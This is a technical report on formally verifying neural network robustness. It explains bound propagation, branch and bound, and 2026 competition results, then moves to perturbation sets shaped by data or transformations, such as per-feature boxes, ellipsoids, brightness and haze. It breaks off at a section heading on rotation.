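# Verifying neural network robustness to domain-shaped perturbations instead of uniform norm balls

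## Norm-ball robustness and how it is proved

Neural network verification seeks to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a specified set. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found in the early 2010s that an imperceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, a history recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Tests cannot rule out such failures because they cover only the inputs someone chose to try.

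Most robustness proofs cover a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Fewer proofs cover sets whose shape comes from the application or its data, such as every view of a road sign from a camera that may have turned by a few degrees. Proofs for these sets reuse most of the methods researchers developed for norm balls.

### The statement to be proved

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and choosing the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

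The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. A perturbation set contains the altered versions of an input that the classifier must still label correctly. Proving robustness means proving that the margin is positive everywhere in this set. The perturbation set and the required output form the specification. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) write the specification as an implication: if the input lies in a given region, then the output has a given property.

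A norm measures the size of a change. The largest-change norm (written ℓ∞) is the biggest change to any single feature, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the largest-change norm, the ball of radius ε is a box, because each feature may independently move up or down by up to ε. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case, in which the input is an image of a handwritten "7" from MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images, and every pixel may vary independently by up to 0.05. The network must score "7" above every other digit on all the images in that box.

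*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that both the norm and the radius belong to the specification. The largest-change norm models many tiny changes at once, while the Euclidean norm limits their combined size. A radius is nearly meaningless without a norm, because the same radius can allow very different changes in a score. For example, suppose that a score is the sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The score can fall by 784 × 0.05 = 39.2 within a largest-change ball of radius 0.05, but by only √784 × 0.05 = 1.4 within a Euclidean ball of the same radius.

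A certificate is a guarantee that a specification holds, either proved for every point of the region or given with a stated statistical confidence. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate of stability is no evidence of correctness, since a network that is confidently wrong about an image may stay wrong throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report both standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate for the stated perturbation set. One network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% when each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. These figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification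 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verification tools.

The tools, called verifiers, differ in soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample for every specification. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown".

### Bound propagation

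Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and the single output

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5.

The classifier chooses class A when s is positive and class B when s is negative, so s is the margin for an input of class A. At the point (2, 1), s is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the classifier chooses A. The specification to prove is that s stays positive when each input moves by up to 0.5 in either direction, so x₁ ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5.

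Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Its simplest form uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 and 4, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 2. Neither range contains negative numbers, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged, and s must be at least 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. This limit is correct, but it doesn't prove robustness because it is negative.

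The slack comes from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. The sum reaches 2 only when x₁ is 1.5, and the difference reaches 2 only when x₁ is 2.5. Linear bounds avoid this by carrying formulas in the inputs instead of numbers. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes CROWN, the standard method of this kind. CROWN first runs an interval pass, which takes little compute, to find which ReLU units are stable, meaning that their input cannot change sign anywhere in the region. A stable unit either is active and passes its input on unchanged, or is inactive and always gives zero. CROWN then works backward from the output, replacing each unit with a linear expression in the previous layer, until only the network's inputs remain.

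In the example both units are active throughout the box. The replacement is exact, and

s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5.

The terms in x₁ cancel. The minimum, at x₂ = 0.5, is 0.5, which is positive, so the point is robust at this radius.

### Branch and bound

When the radius is widened to 0.7, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.4 to 2.4. The second unit is now unstable, meaning it is active in part of the box and inactive in the rest. No single straight line matches it, so CROWN encloses it between two. The upper line joins the unit's values at the two ends of its input range. The lower line may be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope. Here the unit enters s with a minus sign, so only the upper line affects the lower limit on s, and no choice of slope for the lower line can improve it. The resulting limit is −0.1.

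Yet no input in the box gives a negative score. The limit is what *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a false alarm, a product of the approximation. Branch and bound removes it by splitting the problem into smaller cases until each can be proved or refuted. The natural split is on the unstable unit:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is active and s = 2x₂ − 0.5. With x₂ at least 0.3, s is at least 0.1.
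- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the unit gives zero and s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. With the sum at least 1.6, s is at least 1.1.

Both limits are positive and the two cases cover the box, so the specification holds. At radius 0.8 the same procedure refutes the specification, because the box then contains a counterexample, the point (2, 0.2), where s = 2.2 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.1.

| Radius | Interval limit on s | Linear limit on s | True minimum of s | How it ends |
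|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | linear bounds suffice |
| 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | one split suffices |
| 0.8 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | counterexample at (2, 0.2) |

The lower bound of 1.1 in the second case is loose, since the true minimum for that case is 2.1. The bound comes from the corner (1.3, 0.3) of the box, which violates the case's condition x₁ ≤ x₂. This is harmless in a two-unit network. But Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that in a deep network, a split may not tighten the bounds at all unless the method also uses the splitting condition to compute them. β-CROWN does this by adding the condition to the bound as a weighted term and tuning the weight. Verifiers can also split the input region, and they bound many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

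Each unstable unit has two states, so a verifier may have to check up to 2ᵏ combinations for k unstable units, and a larger radius usually makes more units unstable. Good bounds close most branches early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast even in the worst case would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

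### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The 2026 competition gives a fair picture of how well these methods work on real networks. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounds and splits just described. It had also won in 2025, according to the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 instances and gave no wrong answers.

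SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without branching. It proved 544 instances, while the winner proved 1,982. The gap indicates how much branching contributes, though it somewhat overstates the effect because the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those allowed changes to only one pixel. It settled only 123 of 200 instances, at a radius of 1/255, on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to assess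 because the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every instance with a known counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier, and ACT lost points for wrong answers on two others. No tool proved any instance for a set of traffic-sign networks with binary weights.

Some inputs remain hard to verify even on networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy, the verifier left 6.58% of test images undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network has 60.28% certified accuracy with 14.33% undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, the narrower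 network may not be more robust, even though its published certified accuracy is higher.

Verifiers can also give unsound results because of bugs or rounding. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. Most leading tools compute their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error, as LeCates and Wu note of their own tool. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even a verifier that handles rounding correctly bounds the value that exact arithmetic would give, while a deployed network computes a rounded one. A proof whose lower bound is well above zero is safer against both kinds of rounding error than one whose bound is only just positive.

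None of these methods needs the box to be a cube, because verifiers take a separate lower and upper limit for each input. The competition already included other shapes. A benchmark on sentence classification used 1,080 boxes with unequal sides, each just large enough to hold the numerical codes of several rewordings of one sentence. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, as well as all 72 instances of a benchmark built on a learned distribution shift.

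### Where one radius fits

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, caused for example by fog or a new camera. Norm balls were designed for malicious attacks. Wu and colleagues find them useful for that purpose but less relevant to changes in the weather, which often have no simple equation. An attacker who can edit a file may alter any pixel in any direction but wants the edits to go unnoticed, and a small norm ball describes such edits well. It also suits faint sensor noise, which affects each pixel more or less independently.

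Suppose instead that fog replaces 30% of the light from a scene with white haze. A black pixel, at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, rises to 0.3, and every other pixel rises by an amount that depends on its brightness, so one number describes the whole change. A largest-change ball that contains the hazy image needs a radius of 0.3, nearly forty times the 2/255 at which the CIFAR-10 networks above were tested. That ball also lets each pixel move by 0.3 on its own. Pixels in a mid-grey area could then form any pattern with brightness between 0.2 and 0.8, including the outline of another object. No sensible classifier would give the same answer on all those images, so the specification is probably false and a better verifier would not help.

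Camera movement is worse because it moves edges. When a sharp black edge shifts by one pixel against a white background, some pixels change by the full range. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turns through ten degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey. They observe that a large enough ball would contain all the turned images but lose the constraints that tie the pixels together, making the bounds too loose to prove anything. Separate limits for each pixel keep part of that information but are still loose. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark encloses camera movements in such limits and covers movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

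A single radius can also be too cautious, because the most sensitive feature determines the radius for all features. In the two-unit example, x₁ could grow without limit and the answer would remain A, but the largest radius any verifier could certify is just under 0.75, because beyond that a change in x₂ alone can flip the answer.

In this report, a domain-adaptive perturbation set is one whose shape comes from data or from knowledge of the application. The literature has no settled name for the idea, and this one is easily confused with domain adaptation, which means retraining or adjusting a model so that it works on data from a new domain. A domain-adaptive perturbation set instead changes the statement to be proved about the model. Whether a norm-ball certificate also gives some protection against domain shifts is a separate, partly empirical question.

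Researchers have shaped these sets in four main ways:

- Per-feature budgets keep the box but give every feature its own limit, so that a harmless feature may move further than a sensitive one.
- Formulas describe the set through a few parameters with a physical meaning, as in Semantify-NN, a method that, according to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), builds rotation, translation or colour shift into the network so that ordinary norm-ball tools can verify the result.
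- Learned generators are networks trained on examples of a change such as snowfall, and the perturbation set is everything that the generator produces from one clean image as a short code varies over a small region.
- Likely-input regions restrict the proof to inputs to which a model of the data assigns a high enough probability, and leave out the parts of a ball that no real input would ever reach.

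## Different budgets for different features

A largest-change ball gives every feature the same budget, or limit on how far it may move. That is reasonable for pixels, which all measure brightness on one scale, but harder to defend for tabular data, where each column records something different. For example, no single limit makes sense for a loan applicant's age, savings and number of dependants. Rescaling the columns to a common spread removes the difference in units, but some features still change more easily than others, and some change together. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, observe that perturbations limited only by a norm often violate the structure or the statistics of real tables.

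### Boxes with unequal sides

The smallest change to the uniform ball is to use a box with a separate limit for each feature. If εⱼ is the budget of feature j, the perturbation set around an input x contains every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for all j, so a feature with a budget of zero cannot change. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses a more general form, with a lower and an upper bound for each feature. This form also allows global boxes, which cover a fixed region of the input space instead of the area around one data point.

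Verifiers already accept such boxes, with a small change to the bounds. Linear bound propagation ends with a lower limit on the margin of the form a·x + c, where the vector a holds one coefficient per feature. Over a norm ball of radius ε around x₀, the lowest value of this expression is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖*,

a step that *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out for norm balls in general. The dual norm ‖a‖* is the furthest that a change of size 1 can lower the expression. For a largest-change ball it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and for a Euclidean ball it is the Euclidean norm of a. With separate budgets, the last term becomes

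ε₁|a₁| + ε₂|a₂| + … + εₙ|aₙ|.

The same replacement applies wherever the method computes limits for a hidden unit, and the rest of the calculation stays as it was.

In the two-unit example, x₂ limited the radius that any verifier could certify at the point (2, 1) to just under 0.75. With separate budgets, x₁ may move by just under 1.75 while x₂ keeps its limit of 0.75. Both inputs then stay above 0.25, and the same split as before proves that s stays positive. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then s = 2x₂ − 0.5 > 0, and if x₁ ≤ x₂, then s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0. The new box has 2.3 times the area of the largest certifiable square.

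### Ellipsoids for correlated features

A box lets each feature vary independently. In a German data set of loan applicants, the amount of credit and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62 (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, 2021). A box around one applicant includes the unusual combination of a much larger loan and a much shorter repayment period.

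An ellipsoid can follow such correlations. The covariance matrix Σ holds each feature's variance on its diagonal and, in its other entries, how strongly each pair of features varies together. For a change δ to the input, the perturbation set is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r².

The square root of the left-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance, which is smaller for changes that follow the usual pattern of variation. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although the two changes have the same Euclidean length.

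For an ellipsoid, the penalty ε‖a‖* in bound propagation becomes r√(aᵀΣa). This follows from substituting δ = Σ^½u, where Σ^½ is the matrix square root of Σ. The substitution turns the ellipsoid into a Euclidean ball of radius r in u, and Σ^½ acts as an extra linear layer in front of the network.

A linear classifier shows what the change of shape can do. Suppose its margin at some input is 0.5, and that a change δ turns this into 0.5 + δ₁ − δ₂, so the weights are (1, −1). The certified radius is 0.5 divided by the penalty per unit of radius:

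| Perturbation set | Penalty per unit of radius | Radius, weights (1, −1) | Radius, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-change ball | \|a₁\| + \|a₂\| | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Euclidean ball | √(a₁² + a₂²) | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Ellipsoid, correlation 0.9 | √(aᵀΣa) | 1.118 | 0.257 |

With weights (1, −1), only a difference between the two changes can change the classifier's output, and features that move together rarely produce such a difference. The certified ellipsoid extends 0.354 along its short axis and 1.541 along its long axis. It contains the whole certified Euclidean ball and has 4.4 times the ball's area.

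With weights (1, 1), the result is reversed. The classifier is now most sensitive to both features falling together, which the correlation makes likely. The certified ellipsoid lies inside the Euclidean ball and has less than a quarter of its area. Fitting a set to the data can therefore make a specification harder to prove, and the harder specification may be more relevant.

The radii in the table are in different units, so the increase from 0.354 to 1.118 does not mean that robustness tripled. Multiplying every entry of Σ by 4, for example, would halve the ellipsoid's radius without moving its boundary. Fair ways to compare the two sets are to check whether one contains the other, compare their volumes, or see which changes from a fixed list each one covers.

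Tools that accept only boxes can't use the ellipsoid directly. The smallest axis-aligned box around the ellipsoid of radius 1.118 lets each feature move by 1.118 independently, and the lower bound on the margin drops to −1.74. A box rotated to align with the correlation lowers the bound much less, and the extra linear layer lets an ordinary verifier handle it.

### The largest box a network can pass

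Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the largest box around each input on which a trained network can be verified. They choose the budgets ε₁, …, εₙ to maximise their product, which is proportional to the volume of the box, while requiring the correct class to outscore every other class by a small fixed amount throughout the box. In practice they minimise −Σ log εⱼ, which has the same solution and is easier to handle numerically.

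When all features share one radius, a binary search can find the largest radius that can be verified. An MNIST image has 784 separate budgets, so the search needs a direction. Because the exact range of the network's scores is intractable to compute, Liu and colleagues use guaranteed limits instead. At every layer they compute both interval and linear limits and keep the tighter one. They then use the gradients of these limits to decide which budgets to enlarge and which to cut.

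They enforce the constraint with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Each round minimises the objective plus a penalty for violating the constraint and a second term whose weight the algorithm adjusts between rounds. The last round may still leave the box slightly too large, so a final loop multiplies every budget by 0.99 until the limits prove the required margin. The resulting certificate is valid even if the optimisation went badly.

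Liu and colleagues measured the gain by comparing the geometric mean of the budgets with the best uniform radius, on pixels scaled from −1 to 1. The mean was 13% to 18% larger for three ordinary MNIST networks, but only 5% larger for an ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the mean was 3.3 times the uniform radius (0.0072 versus 0.0022).

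The gains were larger for networks that had undergone adversarial training, which includes inputs altered to cause mistakes. The factors were 2.4 to 2.8 on MNIST, 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.2 on SVHN. These networks seem to rely on fewer features, so the others can change more freely. On one MNIST image, some budgets reached 0.4, although training had covered changes of only 0.1.

These gains look much larger when measured by volume. Increasing the budget by 5% in each of 784 dimensions multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁷. But a box with a larger volume does not necessarily contain the uniform ball, because the optimiser may reduce some budgets below the uniform radius to enlarge others. Part of the added volume also contains no real images, because a black pixel's budget extends equally in both directions and half of its range is darker than black.

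The shape of the box depended much more on the network than on the image. Liu and colleagues compared the budgets for different test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of budgets are proportional. The average was 0.977 for an ordinary MNIST network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. In a network trained adversarially to tell a 1 from a 7, the budgets were small around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has. Fitted boxes are therefore useful for finding which features a network depends on. *LEVIS* (2024) also searches for the largest input region in which a network's output is verifiably acceptable, but uses different algorithms.

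### Budgets taken from data

Erdemir and colleagues work in the opposite order. They choose the set first and then train a network to withstand it. Their set contains every change δ with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets the shape. If Ω is diagonal, feature j may move by at most ε/Ωⱼⱼ. They fill in the matrix in several ways:

- The covariance of the training data gives the ellipsoid described above. One variant uses only the class that an attacker wants to imitate, such as legitimate accounts.
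- The correlation between each feature and the label gives larger budgets to more predictive features.
- Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features according to their contributions, give larger budgets to the features that contribute most.
- A mask freezes the features that an attacker cannot change.

The correlation and Shapley rules give influential features the most room, whereas the boxes of Liu and colleagues give them the least.

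The experiments covered malicious software, credit risk and spam. For Windows malware, the network's input was 2,381 features of each program, and the attacks added bytes to the file without affecting what it did. For malicious PDF files, an attack could add, remove or swap objects inside the document. The credit data describe 1,000 loan applicants, and the spam data contain 41,354 samples from Twitter. Erdemir and colleagues gave each method the same training budget, measured by the average Euclidean size of the changes. The table gives the share of attacks that each network still detected. The results for each task are from the training budget at which the covariance of the imitated class helped most, except for PDF files, where Erdemir and colleagues reported only one budget.

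| Task (average size of change) | Ordinary training | Uniform set | Covariance set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware (6.7) | 73.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| PDF malware (1) | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit risk (0.3) | 60.0% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Twitter spam (0.3) | 17.5% | 58.3% | 67.9% |

In these four comparisons, standard accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the uniform and covariance sets. Elsewhere the benefit was smaller. For Windows malware at the largest training budget, the covariance set scored 89.0%, compared with 88.4% for the uniform set, and for spam at a budget of 0.7 it scored lower, at 89.1% compared with 89.6%. The credit result deserves little weight because the network's standard accuracy was about 66%, below the 70% that approving every applicant would achieve on the data set.

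The mask did much better on Windows malware, detecting 95.8% of attacks at the largest budget. It had an advantage because it was designed with knowledge of the attacks, allowing changes only to the groups of features they affect. Still, knowing what an attacker could change helped far more than any statistic of the data.

All of those figures come from attacks that Erdemir and colleagues tried. For proofs, they adapted a verifier based on linear programming, replacing the penalty ε‖a‖* with ε‖Ω⁻¹a‖*. (The formula assumes a symmetric Ω; otherwise the inverse must also be transposed.) They then tried to certify 1,000 spammers with ε = 0.3:

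| Set to be certified, ε = 0.3 | Network trained on uniform set | Network trained on covariance set |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| Shapley budgets | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Label-correlation budgets | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Covariance | 80.2% | 81.3% |

Each row compares two networks on the same set, and the covariance-trained network gains between one and eight points. The differences within each column are far larger, but they compare different sets, which can differ in size even though they share the value 0.3. Erdemir and colleagues rescaled each feature to variance 1. For such data, an ellipsoid based on the covariance of the full training set has a smaller volume than the Euclidean ball of the same radius, unless the features are uncorrelated. Some of the rise from 34.7% to 80.2% may therefore reflect a smaller set.

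The rows for Shapley and label-correlation budgets are harder to explain. By the published definition, the squared weights in Ω add up to 1, so no weight exceeds 1 and each of these sets contains the entire uniform ball with the same ε. A network that is correct throughout the larger set is also correct throughout the smaller one, so certification should succeed less often on the larger set, but in the table it succeeds twice as often. The experiment probably used a different scaling from the printed one, so the column differences are weak evidence that non-uniform sets are easier to certify.

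Erdemir and colleagues also certified the spam networks statistically by adding noise shaped to the data. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends this approach by giving each input its own ellipsoid, based on its nearest neighbours in the data.

### Whether the set describes a threat

A basic objection to certifying a fitted box is that the network determines which changes the certificate covers. For example, for a linear score with weights 10 and 0.1 and a margin of 1, the certified box with the largest area lets the first feature move by up to 0.05 and the second by up to 5. Its area is about 25 times that of the largest certified square, which has a radius of 0.099. But if the first feature is a sensor reading that drifts by up to 0.08 and the second stays fixed, the square covers all of the drift, while the fitted box covers it only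 up to 0.05.

A large fitted box can therefore hide a dangerous dependence on one fragile feature, so its volume does not measure how safe the network is in use. This is not a flaw in Liu and colleagues' work as a study of what networks rely on. Measuring safety, however, requires choosing the budgets from knowledge of how inputs are expected to change, before seeing which budgets the network passes.

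Shapley budgets also depend on a model, although they have the opposite effect. Covariance does not depend on a model, but it usually describes how people or accounts differ from one another, which may have little to do with how a single record changes. For example, age varies widely among loan applicants, but applicants can't change their age. Repeated measurements of the same thing, for example by two sensors, would give a better estimate. Correlations between features matter even when the overall size of the change is right. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) compared uncorrelated noise with correlated noise of the same total variance on two small data sets, and obtained different robustness estimates.

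Network security offers a more direct source of budgets, because experts know which properties of an attack are fixed and which can vary. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) presents specifications for a neural network that detects malicious traffic. The network's input features include the size, direction and timing of the first packets in a connection, and the time since the same two machines last communicated. A specification may fix the opening exchange exactly, let later packet sizes vary within an interval, and require the answer "malicious" whenever connections follow each other too quickly. Marabou, a complete verifier, checked the neural network over these global regions.

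The specifications also supplied extra training examples from inside the regions. Flood and colleagues trained on one collection of traffic and tested on two others. They report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector. For denial-of-service attacks, the network that satisfied the specifications scored 0.91 and 0.95, while the same design without this training scored 0.56 on both. Another version, with a verified uniform radius of 0.1 around each input, scored 0.58. The improvement comes from the added training examples, not from the proof, but it suggests that the expert intervals matched new traffic in ways that the uniform balls did not.

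The choice of set still depended partly on the network. When Marabou returned a counterexample that could not occur in real traffic, Flood and colleagues rewrote the specification to exclude it, and some specifications went through more than 40 revisions. They also narrowed the regions to keep verification computationally feasible. The full descriptions covered nearly all the recorded malicious traffic, but the versions they verified covered 66% to 83% of the denial-of-service traffic and 41% to 57% of the password-guessing attacks. Measuring coverage in this way is a good check on any hand-made set, because it shows how much of the threat a proof leaves out.

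For a separate study of database attacks, Flood and colleagues derived the budgets from what an attacker controls. Attackers can change only the packets they send. They can delay or pad these packets or switch on certain flags, but they can only increase these values. That left about 36 adjustable features in the first 26 packets, each with a one-sided budget. The researchers widened the budgets for random groups of these features until Marabou found an attack that the network would miss. Attacks began to appear once features could move by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Delays worked best, and changing flags alone never worked. With a symmetric ball, the results would also have included changes that no attacker could make.

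The time needed for complete verification grew quickly with network size. Verifying one specification took 41 seconds on a network with about 44,000 parameters and nearly five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million.

Categories are a problem for both boxes and ellipsoids. Tables usually store a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A box that contains both "employed" and "unemployed" also contains records that are both at once, or neither. AURORA, a tool built by Silva and colleagues, tests models on tabular data without proving anything about them. It is designed to reduce the influence of such impossible records on its robustness scores. It also discounts changes beyond a plausible total distance, although a single feature may account for that whole distance.

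Certificates can count changed categories separately from numerical changes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this with a statistical method, tested on census data. The method correctly classified and certified more than 30% of cases at a Euclidean radius of 1.9 for the numerical features when no category could change, but certified none beyond 0.75 when two could.

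## Shifts that can be written as a formula

Separate budgets still let each pixel of an image change independently. When a lamp dims or a camera tilts, all the pixels change together, and a few numbers describe the whole change. A transformation with parameters κ turns an image x into g(x, κ), and the perturbation set contains g(x, κ) for every κ in a chosen range, such as all rotation angles between −10 and 10 degrees. Brightness, rotation and shear (slanting the image) need one parameter each, and translation needs two. The resulting set is a curve or a surface in the space of all images, whereas a ball extends in every direction.

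A program can test every whole-pixel shift of an image, because there are finitely many, but it cannot test every rotation angle. Even a million evenly spaced tests between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees.

### Putting the transformation in front of the classifier

A verifier expects a network and a box of inputs. The set of transformed images is not a box, but the range of the parameters is. The usual solution is to make the transformation part of the network. Take brightness on MNIST, where one number b is added to all 784 pixels:

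1. Fix the image x, so that its pixel values become constants.
2. Build a layer with the single input b and the 784 outputs x₁ + b, …, x₇₈₄ + b. Each output has weight 1 on b, and its constant is the original pixel.
3. Connect these outputs to the classifier. The combined network turns b directly into class scores.
4. Ask an ordinary verifier to prove that the margin is positive for every b between, say, −0.2 and 0.2.

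The classifier itself stays the same, so the proof covers its answers on every brightened or darkened version of x.

The new layer tightens the bounds because it preserves how the pixels change together. For a linear lower bound a·x + c on the margin, a pixel ball of radius ε lowers the bound by ε(|a₁| + … + |a₇₈₄|), while a brightness change of up to ε lowers it by at most ε|a₁ + … + a₇₈₄|. If half the coefficients are 0.01 and the other half are −0.01, a ball of radius 0.2 lowers the bound by 1.57, while the brightness change doesn't lower it.

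The two-unit network benefits in the same way. Adding b to both inputs at (2, 1) changes their sum to 3 + 2b and leaves their difference at 1. For b between −0.5 and 0.5, interval bounds give the exact minimum of 0.5, whereas they gave −0.5 for the square of the same radius. To get this result, the verifier must merge the new layer with the network's first layer. If it bounds x₁ and x₂ separately first, it loses the information that both shift by the same b.

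Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The expression ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1) clips them to that range and adds two units per pixel. The same layer can handle contrast, which multiplies each pixel by 1 + c, because x is a constant and (1 + c)x + b is therefore linear in both b and c. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black, so each adds an unstable unit when the range of b includes both negative and positive values. All these units switch at b = 0, so splitting the range there stabilises them together. Splitting the input range works well with one or two parameters but is nearly hopeless with 784 independent pixels.

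### What is lost by converting to pixel limits

The obvious alternative is to compute how far each pixel can move under the transformation and give those limits to a norm-ball verifier. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) compares this conversion with Semantify-NN, the paper's own tool, which uses the extra layer. On 200 test images per network, they looked for the largest change each method could certify against a randomly chosen wrong class. One version of the conversion gave all pixels the same radius, and another gave each pixel its own limits. The table shows averages for three of their experiments, two on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

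| Method | Hue, CIFAR-10 | Lightness, CIFAR-10 | Saturation, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel radius | 0.2° | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| Separate pixel limits | 1.7° | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Extra layer | 21° | 0.047 | 0.380 |
| Extra layer, range split | 58° | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Smallest change found to cause an error | 87° | 0.263 | 0.444 |

The separate limits are the unequal boxes of the previous section, and they help much less than the extra layer does. For lightness and saturation, the largest certified change is almost as large as the smallest change that causes an error, so a better verifier could certify little more.

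### Haze and contrast

Uniform haze is as easy to handle as brightness. With density ε and haze colour C, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, which is linear in ε. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this formula to compare networks that classify speed-limit signs. It searches for the lowest density at which a network makes a mistake, either by testing single densities or by using the verifier Marabou to check every density up to a given value.

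They verified haze formally but only tested contrast and blur. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) clipped to between 0 and 1, is not linear in ε. Substituting a = 1/(1 − ε) turns the formula into 0.5 + a(x − 0.5), which is linear in a, and a ReLU layer can represent it exactly. The choice of parameter can therefore determine whether a transformation is easy to verify. Their blur is harder to rewrite because its weights depend on the width of a bell curve.

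The formal experiment covered 30 signs for 70 km/h and two small networks. Testing and proof gave the same haze thresholds for all 30 signs, so the proofs added only certainty. The haze thresholds were often inconsistent with the pixel radii. For one sign, the second network withstood larger pixel changes, failing at 0.006 while the first failed at 0.002, but the first withstood denser haze, up to 0.62 compared with 0.53. For another sign, both networks had a pixel threshold of 0.002, but their haze thresholds were 0.45 and 0.23.

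In the tests, which network did best also depended on the conditions. The network with the highest standard accuracy, 98.8%, stayed ahead through much of the haze range but fell behind a similar network once the haze density passed about 0.7. The second network also did better under contrast changes.

### Why rotation is harder

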